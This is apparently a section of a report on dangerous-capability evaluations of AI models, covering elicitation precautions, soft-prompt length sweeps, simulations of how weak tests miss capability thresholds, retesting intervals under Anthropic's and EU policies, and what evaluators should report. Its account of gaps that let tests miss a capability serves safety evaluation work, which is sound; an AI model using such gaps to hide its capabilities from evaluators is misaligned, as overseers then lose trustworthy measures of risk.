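Several precautions in AISI's elicitation protocol apply to these searches. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also check for data leakage, where test material gets into the examples used for tuning, and for differences between the tuning and test data. During the experiments, they look for and fix severe failures, make sure the model can use its tools properly, and try the full range of prompting techniques that might help.

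For a search over prompt length, a pilot could show whether the optimiser needs more steps at 64 tokens than at 4. The evaluator can then set a fair training budget for each length before the main sweep.

AISI also recommends matching the elicitation to the people who might misuse the model, since they differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. For example, a person using a public chatbot can write prompts but can't tune soft prompts, while a group that has stolen the model's parameters can do both and can fine-tune the model. A sweep of written prompts may be enough to assess the threat from the chatbot user, but not the threat from the group.

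According to AISI, research suggests that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A poorly elicited 40B model could therefore perform like a well-elicited 8B model trained on the same amount of data, and the evaluator would overestimate the size threshold by several model sizes.

AISI's researchers report negative as well as positive results, partly to avoid duplicating work. Reporting both also helps the next evaluator choose her settings. If she knows that an earlier sweep tested only lengths that were multiples of eight, she can start with the lengths in between.

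### When to test again

A negative result applies to the model the evaluator tested. As developers train more capable models, the tests have to keep up. Bova and colleagues use simulations to show what happens if the tests fall behind.

Their model places dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity. A test suite has a sensitivity *r*(*u*) at each danger level *u*, which describes how readily the tests detect capabilities at that level. If *y*\* is the level that should raise an alarm and *y* is the model's true level, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

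exp( −∫ *r*(*u*) d*u* ), integrated from *y*\* to *y*

Each stretch of the scale above the alarm level gives the tests another chance to notice. In the simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the alarm level is 5. Sensitivities of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones reproduce the reported results. These are the chances of missing the crossing altogether by the time the AI system reaches level 10:

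| Tests | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | less than 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

With the weak tests, stopping most of the work just above the alarm level makes a miss about five times as likely. If the alarm level is well inside the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for both suites. But putting most of the effort above level 6 delays detection by about one level on average and gives little warning as models approach the alarm level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near current capabilities and tests for more severe dangers.

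They chose the numbers only for illustration, and they acknowledge that the sensitivities are hard to estimate in real evaluations. They also assume in their simulations that tests never give false alarms and that danger rises over time, which rules out a larger model losing a capability and a still larger one regaining it.

Current rules set retesting intervals in different ways. Under the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks, either from automated research or from the model pursuing harmful aims of its own, it has 30 days to publish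 an analysis.

Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The timing of tests depends on the calendar and on the company's judgement of capability and risk, and no fixed increase in training compute triggers a new test. Anthropic also says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. This lets the company adapt its tests, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it chose its pass marks before seeing the results.

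According to the law firm Kennedys, developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They also reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after the model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. This reassessment covers the framework and may not include a full new set of capability tests.

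The Code is optional because developers can meet the EU's legal requirements in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

The effect of testing at fixed intervals depends on how fast models grow. If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, it would increase 1.4-fold between tests held every three months, twofold between tests held every six months, and fourfold between annual tests. The developer could instead test after a fixed increase in compute and let the dates vary. Using both limits would be safer, because elicitation can improve while a model's size stays the same.

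CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington research institute, similarly recommends that government agencies that buy advanced AI systems require both regular evaluations and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

### What to report

CSIS notes that results vary with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and user expertise, and says evaluators should disclose the limits of their tests. It also asks developers to give enough detail for an audit without publishing instructions that would help someone misuse the model. An evaluator can do both by describing her search in detail and keeping any working prompt private.

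The September 2026 object-detection study *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports the prompt lengths, positions and starting vectors it tested, and how much scores varied between seeds. This shows that reporting such detail is practical, and evaluators could do the same for a search for a dangerous capability.

Nordby's pathfinding experiment also reports most of what a reader needs to judge a search over prompt length:

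| What to report | Nordby's pathfinding experiment |
|---|---|
| Settings tested | 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens, on three model sizes |
| Spacing | Each length four times the previous one, after 0 and 1 |
| Repeats | One reported result per setting |
| Optimiser budget | 2,048 steps and about 43 million tokens per prompt, at a learning rate of 0.001 |
| Pass mark | None, because he compared losses |
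| Narrowest window the search could not miss | Not reported, but 48 lengths between 1 and 64 |

The last figure follows from the 47 untested lengths between 16 and 64. The experiment wasn't looking for success windows, so this gap isn't a flaw in it, but it would seriously limit a claim that no prompt length works.

A report that states how wide a window the search would detect should also give the probability of detecting it, because the optimiser can fail. Suppose an evaluator tunes two soft prompts at every multiple of four up to 64 tokens, for 2,000 steps each, and none reaches her pass mark of 60 flaws in 100 programs. If tests with planted behaviours suggest that each run has a 30% chance of missing the capability, and the two runs fail independently, she can report a 91% chance of detecting a window four lengths wide. She should add that a narrower window could have fallen between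 the tested lengths.
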